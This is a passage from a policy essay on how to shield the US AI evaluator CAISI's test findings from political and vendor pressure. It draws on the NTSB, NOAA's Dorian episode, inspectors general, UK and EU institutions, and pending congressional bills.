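The NTSB is the clearest American example of a body that investigates an industry without promoting or regulating it. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Transportation Department and made it fully independent in 1974, partly because its findings often criticised the department's own aviation agency.

Manufacturers take part in National Transportation Safety Board investigations, since nobody else knows the aircraft as well. Boeing's engineers may help examine wreckage and establish facts, but the staff analyse the evidence and the board decides the probable cause without them. Manufacturers can submit their own conclusions, which go into a public file. The board can also subpoena documents. It cannot fine anyone, and courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits over the accident, so companies have less to fear from being candid. In the terms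 of Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm loses less from a bad report.

The weakness of this design is that regulators can ignore the recommendations. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the NTSB recommended changes to the door. The FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of a binding order. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, killing all 346 people on board. Today the transportation secretary must reply to each recommendation in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule for AI would require the government to answer CAISI's warnings without giving CAISI the power to enforce them.

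The NTSB has recently lost some of its political protection. Democracy Forward, which represents the dismissed vice chair Alvin Brown, points out that the law allows the president to remove members only for cause. President Trump removed Brown in May 2025 without giving a reason, and dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican member, in March 2026. *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'* (Funk, 2026) reports that the White House accused Inman of drinking at work and harassing staff, which he denied. *Slaughter* weakens any challenge to such dismissals, especially because the NTSB also judges appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, a role closer to the powers the Court called executive.

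Inman's removal left three members, the minimum the board needs to act, until a newly confirmed airline executive joined. A minimum membership rule stops one ally of the president from acting alone, but it also lets a president paralyse a board by leaving seats empty.

Some evidence still suggests that the investigators kept their independence. In January 2026, after Brown's removal, the board blamed the collision that killed 67 people near Washington largely on the government's own aviation agency, which had put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach. The day after the crash, the president had suggested that diversity policies were responsible. By the time it issued that finding, the board had held public hearings and released evidence for a year, so an official who wanted a different conclusion would have had to contradict the public record.

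AI testers would find this harder to copy. A crash is public, and people immediately demand an explanation. A test of an unreleased model may reveal a danger that nobody outside the vendor knows about, so if CAISI did not report it, nobody would ask why.

### Rules that protect the report

Congress could require CAISI to publish the conclusion of each test within a fixed time, for example 60 days after the model's release. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, a judge can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires. A judge could therefore enforce the deadline if the law said CAISI "shall" publish by then, but not if it said CAISI "may".

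Deadlines also need someone to enforce them. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The government could have fined the late sponsors thousands of dollars a day but had never fined anyone.

A security exception could easily undo the duty to publish, since almost any AI report touches on security. Congress could limit the exception to details that would help an attacker, such as the steps of a working jailbreak, and still require CAISI to publish its overall conclusion. It could also require the official who invokes the exception to give a signed, written reason, and have an inspector general check that reason against the full report.

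Testers can further protect their findings by fixing the method before they know the results, as Hong and colleagues did in the laboratory trial. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) found evidence that this changes what gets reported when they examined large heart disease trials funded by one American institute. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main measure in advance, 17 of 30 trials reported a benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Registration may not explain the whole fall, because treatments may also have become harder to improve on.

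CAISI has to keep its test questions secret from vendors, but it could publish a digital fingerprint of the test plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. Once the report came out, CAISI could release most of the plan so that outsiders could check that the pass mark had not changed.

A contact log would record communications with officials after a test and before its report. Since 1993 an executive order has required the White House office that reviews regulations to record its meetings with outsiders, and required agencies to identify changes made during the review. GAO has found that agencies followed the second requirement unevenly. The Federal Communications Commission generally requires companies to file a summary of a private meeting within two business days. A similar rule for AI would have to cover any official who can restrict a model, because a rule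 limited to CAISI's staff would have missed the June phone call about Anthropic.

Vendors' engineers may be less frank about a fault if a summary in the log goes public the same week, so CAISI might publish the date and names at once and the technical content later.

### When an agency breaks its own rules

Many federal science agencies have scientific-integrity policies, which forbid officials to suppress or alter findings for political reasons. The policy at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, was tested in September 2019, when President Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama and the local weather office publicly corrected him. Days later NOAA issued an unsigned statement criticising the local forecasters. An outside panel found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had broken the policy. He suffered no serious penalty,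 and in 2025 the Senate confirmed him as NOAA's administrator.

The policy did produce a finding that named individuals, which CAISI's staff could not expect now if someone softened a report. But agencies write these policies and can change them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to return to the versions in force on 19 January 2021 and to put a senior appointee in charge of alleged violations. That appointee could be close to the officials a tester wanted to complain about.

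Inspectors general are more independent of an agency's leaders. The Commerce Department's inspector general also investigated the Dorian statement and blamed the department's leadership. She published her report in July 2020, after complaining that officials were delaying it with broad claims of confidentiality. An inspector general can demand an agency's documents and read classified ones, and so is well placed to compare a CAISI draft with the final version. But inspectors general are easy to remove. A federal judge ruled that President Trump broke the law when he dismissed inspectors general in early 2025 without giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but she did not reinstate them.

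Congress could make the comparison routine rather than dependent on a complaint. Each year the inspector general could pick a few evaluations at random, read every draft, and report whether anyone outside the test team changed a conclusion.

### Four homes for an evaluator

Where an evaluator sits determines who can apply pressure and which laws protect it. The table compares four possibilities.

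| Home | Who controls the leadership | Who pays | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside NIST, as now | Commerce Secretary and the White House | Congress, through the department | A superior withholds a report |
| Federally funded research centre | The organisation that runs it under contract | Commerce, as sponsor | The sponsor narrows the work or ends the contract |
| Body answering to Congress | Leaders in Congress | Congress | Vendors lobby the people who control it |
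| Joint testing by several governments | Each government controls its own testers | Each government | A government withdraws |

Keeping CAISI at NIST has practical advantages. CAISI already has staff, agreements with vendors and access to classified work there, and NIST has a long reputation for careful measurement. Every legal duty described above could apply to CAISI without moving its staff.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre funded by the government and run by an outside organisation, as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is run by the California Institute of Technology. Its strongest argument is that such a centre could pay more than the civil service does. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap that applies to most government staff, and senior researchers five times the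 cap or more, so higher pay would make a vendor's job offer less tempting. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a larger one, the proposal points to a software institute with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centres took about 18 months to set up.

The Federation says such a centre would be independent of commercial interests. Federal procurement rules call for these centres to be objective and free of organisational conflicts, but they don't make a centre independent of its sponsor, which would still be the Commerce Department. The proposal quotes experts who think sponsors should set the goals and let the laboratory choose the methods, but it acknowledges complaints that the Energy Department has micromanaged its centres. The criminal conflict statute does not cover contractors' staff, so the contract would have to set equivalent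 limits on shareholdings and job offers.

The proposed centre would also support American exports and promote the adoption of American AI abroad, while assessing the security of the same products. The same combination of duties caused trouble at the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress or the department could easily fix this by giving the export work to someone else.

A testing body that answered to Congress would have the best legal protection from the president. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), *Slaughter* leaves open whether agencies in the legislative branch must follow the new rule. The president cannot dismiss the head of GAO, who serves a 15-year term. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so a congressional testing body could report a danger but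 not block a release. It would also need new powers to access vendors' systems.

Moving AI safety evaluators from the executive branch to Congress would put them under a different set of political superiors. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 with a governing board split equally between the parties. In 1995, a new Republican majority cut off its funding to save money, and no president had to be involved. AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on congressional elections.

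Joint testing makes it harder for any single government to change a conclusion. The network on AI measurement that the American centre founded in 2024 has ten members, including the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU. In February 2026 they published agreed practices for automated tests, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The network shares methods and has no authority over vendors. NIST also said that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there, and other members presumably advocate for their own.

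Under international aviation rules, when an aircraft crashes abroad, the country where it was built may join the investigation and ask for its disagreements to appear in the final report. American investigators disagreed with parts of Ethiopia's report on the 2019 Boeing 737 MAX crash, and published their comments themselves when the report left them out. A joint AI report could let each government attach a dissent, which would expose political pressure on one of them. But governments will share less about models that can help with cyberattacks, and a vendor can refuse to work with any of the governments.

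### Britain and the European Union

A large budget has not made the UK's AI Security Institute legally independent. It has about eight times CAISI's money, but it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, like CAISI, has no founding statute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day his department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services, even though the institute tests Anthropic's models. In 2024 Kyle had promised to make the institute a separate body by law, but it remains inside the department.

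Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute work under the Civil Service Code, which has a basis in statute and requires them to be impartial and to set out evidence accurately, even when ministers find the evidence awkward. They must declare relevant interests, and rules on outside appointments can delay or limit a move to a company they dealt with. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor chosen in 2023 to lead the taskforce that became the institute, agreed to give up personal holdings in companies that build the leading models, while David Sacks, who worked on AI policy in the White House, kept many of his. No law requires the institute to publish its test results, so ministers could withhold one, and a researcher would have to rely on a freedom of information request.

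The EU has written more of these protections into law. Members of the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, must not take instructions from any government. The office's permanent officials may not keep an interest in a firm they oversee if it could impair their independence, and for two years after leaving they must notify the Commission of any new job. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, so the Commission takes a risk if it doesn't explain its decision.

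The AI Act also gives the office a scientific panel of up to 60 experts. They must be independent of AI providers, publish a declaration of their interests, and neither seek nor take instructions from anyone when doing the panel's work. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. This gives outside scientists a legal way to raise a danger that officials might prefer to ignore.

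But the panel can't order a test, and the Commission decides what to do about an alert. The Act protects companies' confidential information and does not oblige the Commission to publish its evaluations. The Commission also works to build up Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with Washington, which objects to EU technology rules. An official could delay a fine to help either effort without breaking a rule on personal interests.

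### Bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) has gone further than any other attempt to put CAISI in statute. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. As drafted that month, the bill would establish the centre inside NIST for five years, double its present funding, and let it pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns. The director would have a seat in White House discussions on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council, so a Commerce official could not keep a finding from the White House.

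The bill does much less to protect findings from the White House itself. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term. The bill would let the director publish evaluations but would not require it or set a deadline. It has no conflict-of-interest clause, and the director would have to consult AI developers, but nobody else outside government, before issuing standards.

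Its confidentiality clause could make things worse by letting a vendor block a report. Information that a developer gives the director could become public only with the developer's consent, and a cautious government lawyer might decide that this covers the answers a model gave during a test. Adding one sentence to specify that the centre's own measurements and conclusions do not belong to the developer would remove the doubt.

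Other bills would give the government more power over vendors. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes an earlier draft that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, under a director appointed by the Secretary, and have it license private verification bodies. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would give that job to a new Under Secretary for AI Security. A single line in the definitions creates the office, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. Another post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, describes a better safeguard in the same bill, an annual GAO report on whether the private auditors remain independent of the industry. Trahan has since revised the bill.

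*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release. Under SAFE, government evaluators working inside the companies would test models, while the other two bills would rely on private verifiers. Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect after 18 months.

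These powers would end CAISI's dependence on vendors' goodwill, but they would also make control of the Commerce Department far more valuable. Under SAFE the Secretary could stop a release, so a vendor with access to the Secretary could hope to win approval for its own model or a delay for a rival's. The 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead put compulsory testing in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department has long experience of classified science but also its own interest in using AI.

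Like the SEER Act, all of these bills will lapse with the current Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in one that Democrats control.

### The case against insulated experts

Some people object to making testers harder for a president to control. In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court argued that voters can hold a president responsible for what officials do only if the president can dismiss those officials. It added that agencies insulated from the president are still exposed to politics, because members of Congress gain influence over them. An AI evaluator with secure funding and a director nobody could remove might pursue its own view of acceptable risk, and voters who disagreed would have no way to change it.

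Protecting a director from dismissal could also hide capture by vendors. Newspapers reported within days that the White House had forced out Collin Burns, but if a protected director grew closer to the vendors over seven years, there might be no event to report. Staff at the audit regulator that KPMG infiltrated had little to fear from the White House, but some wanted jobs at the firm. The president's power to dismiss a captured director is a useful safeguard unless the president is closer to the vendors than the director is.

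Legal protection does not reliably make agencies act independently. A 2023 study by Neal Devins and David Lewis, cited in a Notice & Comment post, found little correlation between legal protection and independent behaviour across federal agencies. Attorneys general have always been removable at will, yet many defended their department's legal judgements from the White House. The FTC had formal protection for 90 years and still swung between the parties' priorities.

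These arguments are strong against a tester that also makes policy but much weaker against one that only publishes its measurements, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does. Congress could allow the Commerce Secretary to overrule CAISI's advice on a model, but only in a signed public document released with CAISI's unaltered report.

In December 2011, FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg concluded that girls of any age could safely buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. Health secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled her, and both women published their reasons, so critics could compare them. In 2013 a federal judge ruled that Sebelius's decision was political and scientifically unjustified. The administration soon dropped its appeal and allowed the drug to be sold without a prescription to buyers of any age. Sebelius could reject the FDA's evidence only in public, which allowed courts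 and voters to judge her decision.
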